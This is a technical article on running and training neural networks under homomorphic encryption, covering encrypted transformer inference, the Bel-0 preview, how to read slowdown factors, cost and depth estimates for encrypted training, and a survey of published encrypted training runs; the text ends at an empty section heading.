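Q, K and V all depend on the customer's text, so these products multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts even when the server can read every weight. Lim and colleagues explain a layout for such products, the bicyclic encoding, which reads a matrix diagonally and wraps around at the edges. A matrix with rows (1, 2, 3, 4), (5, 6, 7, 8) and (9, 10, 11, 12) becomes

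(1, 6, 11, 4, 5, 10, 3, 8, 9, 2, 7, 12).

The path goes one row down and one column to the right at each step, and it reaches every entry because 3 and 4 have no common factor. To multiply two matrices in this form, the server rotates them, multiplies slot by slot and adds the results, which uses only one level. *Tricycle* (Lim, Kalagi and colleagues, 2025) extends the encoding to three dimensions so that one ciphertext can hold several attention heads, the parallel copies of attention in each layer. Designers can also double the capacity by putting a second number in the imaginary part of each slot.

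Another approach packs inputs from many queries into the same ciphertext. This needs far fewer rotations, but the queries have to come from one customer or from customers who share a key.

Multiplying by the weights is less of an obstacle than the size of the models suggests. Eight billion weights fill about 244,000 plaintexts with 32,768 slots each. If every slot is in use and the ciphertext has three primes left, multiplying by a weight takes 36 word multiplications. Storing the weights in this form takes 48 bytes each, or 384 GB in total. Most of the slowdown must come from other operations, and *ELLMo* (Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues, 2026) points to the rotations that packing requires and the deep polynomials for nonlinear functions.

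Softmax is the most awkward of these functions. It turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by computing eˣ for every score and dividing by the total. Lim and colleagues describe a common substitute for the exponential:

eˣ ≈ (1 + x/2ᵏ)^(2ᵏ), with k = 7 or 8.

With k = 7, the server divides x by 128, adds 1 and squares the result seven times. For x = −2, this gives 0.133, close to the true value of 0.135. For x = −300, the true value is practically zero, but 1 − 300/128 is about −1.34, and squaring it seven times gives about 27 quadrillion.

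The server can do the division with Newton's method. To find 1/a, it starts with a guess y and repeatedly replaces it with y(2 − ay). If a = 4, a guess of 0.1 becomes 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and then 0.2499. A guess of 0.6 becomes −0.24, then −0.71, and keeps moving further from 0.25. The starting guess has to be less than 2/a, so the developer needs to know roughly how large the total can be.

Each Newton step uses two levels, so seven squarings, four Newton steps and a final multiplication use 16 levels, twice as many as a refresh restores in Pirillo and Colombo's smallest configuration. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's numbers by their standard deviation, needs a similar procedure to compute an inverse square root.

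Softmax also needs protection against large scores. Ordinary software first subtracts the largest score from every score, which leaves the result unchanged and keeps every exponential at or below 1. Finding the largest score under encryption takes many comparisons, so the server subtracts a fixed number or an estimate of the maximum instead. Tricycle uses a statistical estimate.

### From BERT to text generation

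Most published systems run BERT-Base, a 2018 model with about 110 million parameters that classifies text but doesn't generate it. Lim and colleagues compare three systems that process one input at a time on GPUs.

| System | Nonlinear functions | Time for BERT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| THOR | close approximations | 602 seconds |
| Powerformer | simpler replacements, with retraining | 344 seconds |
| Tricycle | close approximations | 101 seconds |

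Tricycle's time is for 128 tokens on a single GPU. Powerformer shows that simpler functions can save a lot of computation, but Tricycle is more than three times faster without changing the model, because it packs data better and handles key switching carefully. Systems that pack many inputs together report time per input, which isn't comparable with the time for a single input run alone. MOAI takes 284 seconds per input using GPUs, and ARION takes 225 seconds using ordinary processors.

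Encrypted inference time also depends on the hardware. *EncryptedLLM* reports that its GPU implementation ran one pass through GPT-2, an early text generator, more than 200 times faster than its CPU baseline.

Generating text adds problems because a model produces one token at a time, and each new token has to attend to all previous ones. The server caches their keys and values to avoid recomputing them. Under encryption, this cache consists of ciphertexts, which take up memory and eventually need refreshing.

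The server also has to pick the next token without seeing the scores. Early systems selected the token with the highest score, which requires comparing encrypted numbers across a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Newer ones draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and a random number of 0.6 selects the second token because 0.8 is the first total above it. The server still has to compare the random number with every total, but it doesn't have to compare the tokens with each other. Hyperion, one such system, takes substantially less work than picking the highest score. Alternatively, the customer can decrypt the scores, choose a token and send it back encrypted, but then has to do this for every token.

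*SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at the encryption company Duality and MIT, counts 20 CKKS-based systems for language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Only a fifth of them run a standard model without retraining or replacing parts of it and keep the whole prompt encrypted. A published time may therefore be for an easier task than running the standard model on a fully encrypted prompt. For example, *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (Zhang, Zheng and Bao, 2025) reports 1.61 seconds per token for a 6-billion-parameter model, but the customer runs the open base model unencrypted and the server computes only the small LoRA matrices.

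### Bel-0

On 30 November 2026, the company Belfort released Bel-0, a public preview of an encrypted language model. It runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. According to De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, Bel-0 starts answering within five seconds and is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives its speed as 1.7 tokens per second, which De Poorter rounds to two.

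At that speed, a 100-token answer takes about a minute. A prompt can have at most 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together at most 513, so the longest answer to a full-length prompt takes just under four minutes. Users can't ask follow-up questions, because the next prompt would have to include the earlier exchange. To lengthen the context, Belfort would have to spread the prompt and the cache over several ciphertexts, adapt attention to work across them and adjust the precision of the calculations.

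Bel-0 runs a model about 70 times larger than Tricycle's on a prompt of the same length, in a twentieth of the time. It uses eight GPUs instead of one, and each may be faster, but its total GPU time is still less than half of Tricycle's.

Each token passes through 32 layers, which leaves about 18 milliseconds per layer. Jayashankar and colleagues took 14.5 milliseconds to refresh one ciphertext on a single B200. If Belfort's refreshes took as long, eight GPUs in parallel could do about ten per layer, with no time left for anything else. Further speed gains will therefore depend on fewer or faster refreshes.

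The preview doesn't yet protect anyone's data. All its users share one secret key, and Belfort publishes the seed that generates it, so anyone who obtains a ciphertext can decrypt it. The company recommends the preview for test data only. Because users share a key, the server has to store only one set of evaluation keys, about 45 GB. Belfort says testers have run the system with their own keys. A customer who did this would have to upload 45 GB of evaluation keys once, which takes an hour at 100 megabits per second.

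By comparison, the traffic for each request is small. A request adds roughly 0.5 MB, most of it the encrypted prompt, and streaming a 100-token answer brings the total to 1.4 MB. The server can still see when each request arrives, how large it is and which network address it comes from.

Belfort considers Bel-0 fast enough for jobs that can run overnight, such as classifying documents or summarising records. Llama 3.1 8B can handle these jobs, although it is far weaker than current frontier models. The company plans models with 27 and 70 billion parameters.

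### What a slowdown factor compares

Published slowdown factors vary widely. In 2024, the cryptographer Nigel Smart told Fortune that computing on encrypted data was "maybe 100,000 times slower". Al Badawi and colleagues put the slowdown for language models at about 10,000 times, and Kun gives 50 times for one of the HEIR models. Much of the variation arises because these factors compare different things.

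Kun's recommender takes five minutes with encryption on one CPU thread and 10 milliseconds without it, a factor of 30,000. Colleagues of Kun's ran the encrypted version on a GPU in about 500 milliseconds. The factor of 50 compares that GPU time with the unencrypted time on the CPU. It is useful to someone who already has a GPU and wants to know how long customers will wait, but it is far too low as a measure of the extra work encryption causes.

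The problem with the fraud detector's factor of 4,000 is the network's small size. Its layers have 128, 64 and 2 neurons and its input has 82 numbers, so one pass takes fewer than 19,000 multiplications, which a modern processor core can do in about 10 microseconds. Most of the unencrypted time of 0.5 milliseconds is probably the fixed overhead of starting the calculation. Without that overhead, the factor would be about 200,000. The encrypted version also wastes capacity, because the 82 numbers fill only a tiny part of a ciphertext with room for about 32,000.

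For language models, the number of simultaneous users matters most. To generate a token, a GPU has to read all the weights from memory, but it can use them for many users at once. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a benchmark of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. With five simultaneous requests, the system generated 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. With 1,536, it generated 48,929 tokens per second, but only 32 per user. If an encrypted model were compared with this system at the higher load instead of the lower one, its calculated slowdown would be 61 times higher based on total throughput, but five times lower based on speed per user.

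The next table applies this to Bel-0. Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 GB and a B200 reads roughly 8 TB per second, so one GPU can generate at most about 500 tokens per second for a single user. *99.5k tps on a B200* reports 99,500 tokens per second for the same model on a fully loaded GPU. The costs assume $5 per GPU-hour. Belfort estimates 2,800 tokens per dollar when several users share one B200.

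| Comparison | Bel-0 | Without encryption | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed for one user | 1.7 tokens/s | up to 500 tokens/s | 290 |
| GPU time per token, one user | 4.7 s | 0.002 s | 2,400 |
| Throughput of eight B200s | 1.7 tokens/s | 796,000 tokens/s | 470,000 |
| Tokens per dollar, several users | 2,800 (estimate) | 72 million | 26,000 |

The first row shows how much longer a customer waits for an answer. The third matters to a provider that wants to replace an existing service, and it is the least favourable to Bel-0, which currently serves one user at a time. The last row is the most relevant to future prices, but it depends on a system that Belfort hasn't released. At $5 per GPU-hour, Bel-0 now generates about 150 tokens per dollar, so the estimate assumes an 18-fold improvement. Separate keys for each customer could make this difficult. A B200 has less than 200 GB of memory and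 each customer's evaluation keys take 45 GB, so one GPU can serve at most four customers unless the server moves keys in and out of memory.

Readers can work backwards from a factor to find its unstated baseline. If Bel-0 is said to be 70 times slower than the unencrypted model, the baseline must be about 120 tokens per second, well below what one B200 can deliver to a single user. If that baseline ran on one GPU and Bel-0 on eight, each encrypted token would cost about 560 times as much. A cost factor of around 600 would therefore be consistent with Belfort's published speed, but only if the unencrypted GPU also served just one customer. At an estimated 2,800 tokens per dollar, a million encrypted tokens would cost $357, so a factor of 600 would imply an unencrypted price of about 60 cents. At full load, a million unencrypted tokens would take about 1.4 cents' worth of GPU time.

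## Estimating the cost of encrypted training

Without encryption, training the digit network from the previous section takes about twice as many multiplications per image as inference. The forward pass takes 50,880 and the backward pass 51,520, almost all of them for the first layer's weights. For deeper networks, the ratio is closer to three, because the backward pass must also propagate the error through every layer after the first. Under encryption, the ratio can exceed 100.

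### One update, item by item

The inference estimate for this network included 27 key switches, 26 of them for rotations. *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) gives formulas for the key switches that training adds when the server stores weights by diagonals, as it did in the inference estimate. Training needs bootstrapping and therefore N = 65,536, which gives 32,768 slots. The server fills these with a batch of 32 images, each padded to 1,024 numbers and interleaved so that neighbouring slots hold the same pixel of different images. The table applies Mihara's formulas to one weight update.

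| Step | Key switches |
|---|---|
| Forward pass with readable weights | 27 |
| Extra for encrypted weights | 12 |
| Carrying the error back to the hidden layer | 26 |
| Computing the derivatives for all weights | 100 |
| Adding up the derivatives of 32 images and copying the results | 800 |
| Total | 965 |

Because the weights are ciphertexts after the first update, the forward pass needs the 12 extra key switches counted earlier for encrypted weights.

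To carry the error back, the server multiplies it by the transposed weight matrix, in which rows and columns are swapped. Without encryption, a program can read the same numbers in a different order. When the matrix is encrypted as diagonals, the server has to rotate all but the first. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has the diagonals (1, 4) and (2, 3). Its transpose has the diagonals (1, 4) and (3, 2), so the server rotates only the second. The second layer has 16 diagonals and needs 15 rotations.

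The derivative for a weight is the error at its output times the value at its input. Both are encrypted, and the server needs one of these products for each of the 80 diagonals in the two layers. Each product contains separate results for the 32 images. Adding the 32 results takes five rotations per diagonal, and copying the total back to all 32 positions takes five more, for the 800 rotations in the table. Mihara's cost model for an earlier design left out some of this copying, and its estimates were too low.

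The server also has to refresh the weights. In the form used for computation, they fill 80 ciphertexts, each with 32 copies of the same numbers. Mihara's program keeps only one copy of each number before refreshing, which reduces the 80 ciphertexts to three for this network. At the earlier ratio of 221 multiplications per refresh, three refreshes take about 400 billion word multiplications. Everything else takes about 100 billion, because most key switches act on ciphertexts with few primes left.

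One update therefore takes about 500 billion word multiplications, or 15.5 billion per image, roughly 100 times the 149 million for inference. Refreshes account for 80% of the total, close to the maximum of 86% that Pirillo and Colombo report. At the speed assumed for inference, an update takes 170 seconds on one processor thread. Mihara's CPU version took 143 seconds per update for a smaller network, so the estimate is at least of the right order of magnitude.

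Much of this work doesn't depend on the number of images. The server can process 16 groups of 32 images with the same weights, add up their derivatives, and do the summing, copying and refreshing once. An update on 512 images takes about 700 billion word multiplications, or 1.4 billion per image, which is only nine times as many as inference. Ten passes through MNIST's 60,000 training images would take about three days on one thread, compared with 36 days in batches of 32. However, larger batches mean fewer updates per pass, so the network may need more passes to reach the same accuracy. Inference can also be batched by filling the ciphertext that held four copies of one image with four different images, which would make both ratios of training to inference four times as large.

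Other layouts avoid the transposition but leave more ciphertexts to refresh. Nandakumar, Ratha and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Neural Network Training on Encrypted Data* (2019), rejected diagonal packing because they expected the reordering between layers to require more refreshes. They gave every weight its own ciphertexts, with a copy in each slot. The server never has to rearrange these weights, but for the digit network it would have to refresh more than 50,000 ciphertexts instead of three. In their system, the three matrix products for the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight derivatives took almost 80% of the time.

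### The depth of one update

The number of levels an update uses determines how often the server has to refresh. Pirillo and Colombo give formulas for this number in networks with H hidden layers and the activation function z² + z. Their design alternates between a row layout and a column layout, so that each layer's output is already in the right order for the next layer. A weighted sum uses one level in the row layout and two in the column layout, where the server also has to multiply the ciphertext by a mask of zeros and ones to remove unwanted partial sums from some slots.

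With ten hidden layers and standard backpropagation, the levels add up as follows:

1. In the forward pass, five layers use two levels each and five use three, including one for the activation function. The output layer uses one more, for a total of 26.
2. On its way back to the first layer, the error passes through ten weight matrices, which use 15 levels, and ten derivatives of the activation function, which use ten.
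3. The server multiplies the error by the first layer's input and then by the learning rate, which uses two.

The total is 53 levels, ten of them for masks. The general formulas are:

Forward pass: ⌊2.5H⌋ + ⌊1.5 + (H mod 2)⌋

Backward pass and update, standard: ⌊2.5H⌋ + 2

Backward pass and update, local: ⌊5.5 − (H mod 2)⌋

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and H mod 2 is 1 if H is odd and 0 if it is even. Pirillo and Colombo devised the local version. Each hidden layer gets a small classifier that predicts the label directly, and the layer learns only from that classifier's error, so the error never travels back more than one layer.

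| Hidden layers | Forward pass | Total, standard | Total, local |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 11 |
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| 10 | 26 | 53 | 31 |

The forward pass still gets deeper with every layer, so the local version can save at most about half of the levels. The extra classifiers also have weights that the server must update and refresh. Pirillo and Colombo give the saving for H hidden layers as ⌊2.5H⌋ − 3 − (H mod 2), but the last term should be added, not subtracted. For three hidden layers, their formula gives 3, while the actual saving is 18 − 13 = 5 levels.

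A refresh restores eight levels in Pirillo and Colombo's smallest configuration, so 53 levels require at least seven refreshes in a row and 31 require at least four. The actual number can be higher because the server may also have to refresh each layer's activations. During inference, the server can discard a layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but training needs them again in the backward pass, so the server has to store them as ciphertexts. Refreshing the error halfway through the backward pass doesn't restore the levels of the stored activations, and the product of the two has only as many levels as the one with fewer.

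Stored activations, evaluation keys and intermediate results also take up memory. Pirillo and Colombo's smallest encrypted model is 52 MB, but training it required 76 GB at the peak. Ordinary training software can save memory by discarding activations and recomputing them later. Under encryption, this would mean repeating the forward pass, including any refreshes.

### Why depth grows with every update

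In the one-neuron layer from the beginning, the output is a = z², where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The derivative for w₁ is 4(a − t)zx₁, which contains the third power of w₁, so after one update the new weight is a cubic polynomial in the old one. Each further update triples the degree, which reaches 3¹⁰ = 59,049 after ten updates. Since a multiplication can at most double the degree, ten updates need at least 16 multiplications in a row, however the server arranges them.

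Real designs use more levels than this minimum. A network with one hidden layer uses eight levels per update, so without bootstrapping, the 25 levels available at N = 65,536 allow three updates and the 52 levels at N = 131,072 allow six. A network with ten hidden layers needs more than 52 levels for a single update with standard backpropagation.

Li and Huang (2020), in *Faster Secure Data Mining via Distributed Homomorphic Encryption*, give two reasons why deep networks are impractical to train under encryption. Computing their derivatives takes more successive multiplications, and they typically need more updates to converge. The total multiplicative depth is the depth of one update times the number of updates. Ten passes through MNIST in batches of 32 take 18,750 updates. If each update uses eight levels, training requires a total depth of 150,000 levels.

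The server can count levels without reading any data, so it can plan refreshes in advance. Mihara's program has a mode that refreshes the weights only when the next update would run out of levels. If the last batch of a pass isn't full, the server may need an extra level to mask the empty positions, which can disrupt this plan, so it helps to choose a batch size that divides the number of training examples.

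### From small images to language models

Published inference times give a quick lower bound on the time needed to train larger networks. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2026) calls efficient batch processing a prerequisite for practical training. It reports that ResNet-20, a 20-layer image recognition network, took 8.86 seconds per image on batches of 512 encrypted images. At that speed, one forward pass over the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, would take about five days. A hundred forward passes would take 1.4 years, not counting the backward passes that training also requires.

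A similar calculation is possible for Bel-0, the encrypted language model from the previous section. If Bel-0 takes five seconds (De Poorter's upper limit) to read 128 tokens (Belfort's maximum), reading a million tokens takes 7,813 prompts and about 11 hours. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, a small dataset for fine-tuning. Meta pretrained the underlying Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take about 18,600 years to read at the same rate.

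These figures cover forward passes only, and several of their simplifications affect the result:

| Simplification | Effect of correcting it |
|---|---|
| No backward pass | about three times as much arithmetic, plus the extra work that encryption adds |
| Readable weights | more work, because every product needs two ciphertexts |
| Scores only for the token after the prompt | more work, because training needs them at every position |
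| Texts of at most 128 tokens | more work per token, because attention compares each token with more others |
| Five seconds for every prompt | less time, because five seconds is an upper limit and includes the first token of the answer |
| One text at a time | less work per token if several texts share the GPUs |
| Eight GPUs | less time with more GPUs, but the same total GPU time |

Refreshing the weights also adds a lot of time. At the 14.5 milliseconds per refresh cited earlier, refreshing the 244,000 ciphertexts that hold eight billion weights takes over seven minutes on eight GPUs. Refreshing would add 40 days to the 11 hours if the weights were updated after every 128-token text, or 15 hours if they were updated after every 64 texts.

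Using more GPUs would shorten training but wouldn't reduce its cost. The forward passes for 15 trillion tokens take 149,000 GPU-years, so 100,000 GPUs could finish them in 18 months if the work divided perfectly. At $5 per GPU-hour, the forward passes would cost about $6.5 billion. Sharing GPUs among several texts could lower the cost, but the 18-fold improvement in Belfort's estimate is for answering users' requests and may not apply to training. Fine-tuning is much closer to practical, especially if most of the model stays frozen.

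### Training without seeing the loss

An operation count covers one run with settings that work. On unencrypted data, developers often start several runs, watch the loss and stop the bad ones early. A server that can't read the loss has to finish every run. Trying five learning rates therefore requires five complete runs, even if four of them fail within the first few updates.

The one-neuron layer trained well with a learning rate of 0.001, but with 0.1 its output jumps from 4 to 219 after one update and to about 720 million after two. Anyone watching the loss would stop there, but a server that can't read the encrypted loss would continue for thousands more updates.

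Weights that grow out of control during training may still look normal at the end, because the sine function used in CKKS bootstrapping can map them back to ordinary sizes.

The data owner can reduce this risk by choosing the settings on similar public data or on an unencrypted sample. The server can also compute the loss under encryption and send it to the owner, who decrypts it and replies only with whether to continue. Each check requires sending one small ciphertext, plus a forward pass if it uses separate test data. Mihara's test program decrypts intermediate results to report accuracy and the range of activations, but Mihara warns that in real use these reports must not appear in the server's logs.

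### Values that leave their range

A developer can measure the range of activations before encrypted inference, because the weights no longer change. During training, every update changes the weights, and the activations and derivatives change with them. In one of Mihara's runs, which refreshed every hidden activation, some values exceeded the range the refresh supports. The program didn't limit them, and the error in the activations grew.

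Approximating the loss can make this worse. For logistic regression, a model with a single layer, each training example pulls on the weights with strength 1/(1 + eˣ). Here x is the margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer. If the margin is 30, the pull is practically zero, because the model has nothing left to learn from that example. Li and Huang replace this function with the polynomial

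0.5 − 0.0843x + 0.0002x³.

The polynomial is negative for margins between about 6.6 and 16.4, so the update pushes the margin back down, which does little harm. Above 16.4 the polynomial is positive again and rises quickly. At a margin of 30 it gives 3.4 instead of zero, and the update increases the margin further. The next update is then even larger, and the weights can grow without limit.

Very small values cause the opposite problem. If a refresh is accurate to 17 bits after the binary point, its error is about 0.000008. A weight change of 0.000001 is lost in that error, and many such changes may never add up to a visible improvement. Nandakumar and colleagues found that rounding errors can build up over layers and updates and prevent a network from converging. Carefully chosen precision kept the loss of accuracy small. In an unencrypted test, a network with 8-bit inputs and 16-bit weights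 reached 96% accuracy, compared with 96.4% in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

### Optimisers under encryption

The simplest optimiser multiplies the derivatives by a fixed learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. Language models are usually trained with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step for each weight. Adam keeps a running average v of the squared derivatives and divides each step by √v, which requires a square root and a division for every weight at every update.

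Newton's method can compute 1/√v with additions and multiplications by repeatedly replacing a guess y with y(3 − vy²)/2. Each round uses two levels. If the derivatives range from 0.0001 to 1, v ranges from 0.00000001 to 1. The guess has to start near 1, because a much larger guess would diverge when v = 1. For the smallest v the answer is 10,000, but each round makes the guess at most 1.5 times larger, so getting within 1% takes 25 rounds and 50 levels, compared with eight levels for the whole update in the small network. A better polynomial would need fewer levels, but the wide range of v would still make the calculation difficult. Clipping, which scales down unusually large updates, also needs a division, plus a comparison.

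Encrypted training therefore mostly uses plain gradient descent or momentum. Momentum adds part of the previous steps to the current one, which requires only multiplications by known constants. The programs by Mihara and by Pirillo and Colombo both use a variant called Nesterov momentum, which needs a second number for each weight. The server has to refresh these numbers too, which raises the refresh work in the digit network from 400 to 800 billion word multiplications per update. Refreshing everything twice for precision, as Pirillo and Colombo do, raises it to 1.6 trillion.

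Changing the learning rate during training also takes extra work. Mihara's program stores the momentum already multiplied by the learning rate, so it has to rescale the stored values whenever the rate changes.

### What a decrypted result can reveal

After training, the owner decrypts the weights and may want to publish them. With CKKS, publishing them makes the attack by Li and Micciancio possible, because the server still has the ciphertexts.

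The small LWE example shows how it works. The ciphertext was a = (300, 517) and b = 69, and the key was s = (1, −1). Computing b − a·s gave 286, which is the scaled message 256 plus an error of 30. TFHE and BFV would round this to 256, but in CKKS the owner would publish 286. Anyone who has the ciphertext can then subtract 286 from 69 and gets

300s₁ + 517s₂ = −217 mod 1,024.

This equation no longer contains an unknown error. If the key's entries can only be −1, 0 or 1, then (1, −1) is the only solution. A real CKKS ciphertext gives N such equations for the key's N coefficients, which is normally enough to find the key. The server could then decrypt all the training data.

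The attack requires both the ciphertext and its decrypted value, so an owner who keeps the results private is safe from it. The owner becomes vulnerable by publishing the weights, returning them to the server unencrypted, or reporting the exact loss so that the server can adjust the learning rate. The usual defence is to add much larger random noise before release, which reduces precision. Noise a million times larger than the error removes about 20 bits, more than the 17.5 bits of precision Mihara measured after one refresh. The noise also has to increase with the number of results released, so the owner should decide in advance how many to release and leave enough precision for them.

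### A checklist for an estimate

1. Calculate the number of updates from the number of examples, passes and batch size. Multiply by the number of runs needed to find good settings.
2. Count the levels in one update, including those for masks, packing and unpacking.
3. Choose N and the modulus, and check how many levels remain after a refresh at the required precision.
4. Count key switches separately for work that the server repeats for each group of examples and work that it does once per update.
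5. Count the ciphertexts to refresh, including momentum and any stored activations. Double the number if the precision requires two passes.
6. Estimate peak memory from the evaluation keys, stored activations and intermediate results, as well as the weights.
7. Train an unencrypted copy of the network with the same polynomials, batch order and learning rates. Record the largest value entering every refresh and every approximation throughout the run.
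8. Time a few encrypted updates at the final security level, including at least one refresh, and multiply by the number of updates.

The unencrypted copy is also the best reference for detecting a failing run. The owner can decrypt the weights after a few updates and compare them with the copy's weights at the same point.

| What the owner finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The weights match at first, then differ suddenly | a value left the range of a refresh or an approximation |
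| The weights drift apart gradually | too little precision |
| The weights stop changing while the copy's still improve | updates smaller than the refresh error |
| Slots that should hold zero contain other numbers | a missing mask or a wrong rotation |
| The weights have an ordinary size, but the network only guesses | the run diverged and a refresh wrapped the values back into range |
| The weights match, but the network performs badly | a poor choice of settings, with no fault in the encryption |

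## What fully encrypted training runs have achieved

In November 2026, Mihara reported a complete encrypted training run that took 49 minutes on one graphics card. The network had 6,832 parameters and was trained on 4,800 encrypted images of digits. In some earlier papers on networks with hidden layers, only part of the training ran on encrypted data, in one case a single update, and the accuracy figures came from unencrypted training with the same arithmetic. This saves months of computing time, but a paper's running time and accuracy can then come from different experiments.

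### Logistic regression

Encrypted training started with logistic regression, which needs few multiplications in a row for each update and has no hidden layers to backpropagate through. The first CKKS versions had no bootstrapping, so they could run only a few updates. Han and colleagues added bootstrapping in 2018, and their model reached 96.4% accuracy on a two-class version of MNIST, according to Pirillo and Colombo.

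A single layer limits accuracy even on this easy task. Pirillo and Colombo's smallest network, which has one hidden layer of 32 neurons, reached 99.67% accuracy, making about a tenth as many mistakes as the single-layer model.

### Encrypting every bit separately

Nandakumar and colleagues (2019) described their work as the first attempt to train a deep network on encrypted data non-interactively, meaning the data owner sends the data once and takes no further part until the result comes back. *Data Privacy with Homomorphic Encryption in Neural Networks Training and Inference* (2023) dates the first method that used homomorphic encryption in neural network training to a 2017 paper by Hesamifard and colleagues.

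Nandakumar and colleagues used BGV but encrypted every number bit by bit, with 8 ciphertexts for an input and 16 for a weight. Each ciphertext held the same bit for a whole batch of images. This turned additions and multiplications into slow circuits of logic gates, but it let the server look up the sigmoid in an encrypted table instead of approximating it with a polynomial. The sigmoid's derivative needs no second table, because it equals f(1 − f), where f is the value the server has already looked up.

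The timings cover two networks. The larger one had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 32 neurons, and 104,938 parameters. The smaller one took images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels and had hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, with 2,778 parameters.

| Network | Threads | One update on 60 images |
|---|---|---|
| 784-128-32-10 | 1 | 1.5 days |
| 64-32-16-10 | 1 | 9 hours 24 minutes |
| 64-32-16-10 | 30 | 40 minutes |

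The paper's abstract reports a speed-up of more than 50 times, which matches the ratio between the first and last rows. Shrinking the network gives a factor of about 4, and using 30 threads gives a factor of 14. The speed-up from threading depended on the packing. With a simpler packing that put different parts of one image in the same ciphertext, 30 threads still took 6.5 hours.

All these times are for a toy ring of dimension 600, which isn't secure. At dimension 27,000, which gives about 80 bits of security, operations took 40 to 60 times as long, but each ciphertext could hold 1,800 images instead of 60. If those factors apply to the 40-minute update, one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images would take 38 to 57 days.

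The 96% accuracy cited earlier comes from 50 passes of unencrypted training with the same integers. Nandakumar and colleagues then computed one batch under encryption and got exactly the same result as without it. This is good evidence that the program is correct, because BGV arithmetic is exact. However, nobody trained the network to 96% on encrypted data.

They estimated that encrypted training was four to five orders of magnitude slower than ordinary training (10,000 to 100,000 times). *Data Privacy with Homomorphic Encryption in Neural Networks Training and Inference* misreports this as "four to five times slower", which understates the slowdown by a factor of thousands.

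Lou and colleagues designed Glyph in 2020 to avoid slow bit-by-bit multiplication. Glyph computes weighted sums in an integer scheme, converts the ciphertexts to TFHE for the activation functions, and converts them back. The 2023 paper reports that Glyph cut training time by 69% to 99% compared with earlier methods, making it between 3 and 100 times faster. Pirillo and Colombo list its security as 80 bits and its accuracy on MNIST as 96.6%, with the same layers as Nandakumar and colleagues' larger network.

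Part of Glyph's advantage may come from an easier task. *Training Encrypted Neural Networks on Encrypted Data with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Colombo, Falcetta and Roveri, 2024) counts Glyph among the methods that train only the last layers of a network pretrained on unencrypted data.

### TFHE and direct feedback alignment

Colombo and colleagues built a system entirely from TFHE logic gates. Every gate except NOT includes a refresh, so training can continue for any number of updates. But all numbers are integers with a fixed number of bits, 22 in their main test. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the error by one weight matrix after another, so the error can grow too large for 22 bits.

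Direct feedback alignment avoids this by sending the output error straight to every hidden layer through a matrix of fixed random numbers. Suppose the errors at two outputs are 2 and −1, and the random numbers for a hidden neuron are 1 and −3. The neuron's error is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−3) = 5, which the server multiplies by the derivative of the activation function. Backpropagation does the same but uses the neuron's actual weights instead of 1 and −3. The method still works because the weights tend to align with the random numbers during training. Learning rates are powers of two, such as 1/256, so the server can apply them by shifting bits.

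The main test used 50 images of the digits 0, 1 and 2 and a network with layers of 4, 2 and 3 neurons. Three passes took 13,140 minutes (about nine days), roughly 290,000 times as long as the 2.75 seconds needed without encryption. The encrypted and unencrypted networks had identical weights and were both 91.9% accurate. Unlike the 2019 work, this was a complete training run on encrypted data.

Most of the running time is due to the multiplier's design. The server multiplies two 22-bit numbers in 22 rounds of selecting and adding. In each round, selecting takes three gates per bit and adding takes five, so one multiplication takes 22 × 22 × 8 = 3,872 gates. At 10 milliseconds per gate, the figure Colombo and colleagues cite, this takes 39 seconds. At the speed assumed in earlier sections, a CKKS server could do nearly 200 ciphertext multiplications in that time, each on 32,768 pairs of numbers.

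Pirillo and Colombo's description of the network implies that pooling leaves 16 numbers per image, which would give the network 78 weights. One image would then need 78 multiplications for the forward pass, 18 for the random matrices and 78 for the weight derivatives. At 39 seconds each, these 174 multiplications would take about 6,800 seconds, compared with the measured time of 5,256 seconds per image.

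Without packing, training time grows with the number of weights. Colombo and colleagues estimated that training a network with 200 hidden neurons under encryption on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, would take 1.5 × 10¹¹ minutes, or about 285,000 years. They trained it only without encryption, and it reached 86% accuracy.

Splitting the data between machines and averaging the resulting weights helps only a little. Using two machines halved the small network's training time, but its accuracy fell from 91.9% to 86.7%. In an unencrypted test on Fashion-MNIST, averaging 64 models reduced accuracy from 86% to 77%.

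Using fewer bits would save more, because the number of gates grows with the square of the number of bits. *Neural Network Training on Encrypted Data with TFHE* (2024) describes training with 4-bit values, but according to Pirillo and Colombo the data owner has to re-encrypt the ciphertexts after every batch. The CKKS design in *Neural Network Training With Homomorphic Encryption* (Mihara, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2020) also needs the owner's help to refresh the weights.

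TFHE can compare encrypted numbers exactly, which is an advantage for training. Colombo and colleagues used this to choose between training settings without decrypting anything, so the owner doesn't have to inspect each model. The server trains one network for each setting, counts each network's correct answers on validation data, finds the highest count and uses encrypted selection bits to copy out that network's weights. In a test with four settings and a dataset of penguin measurements, each network took 3.4 days to train, and the server had to finish all four before making the selection, which took about 20 seconds. The chosen network was 93.3% accurate on test data.

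### How ReBoot arranges the numbers

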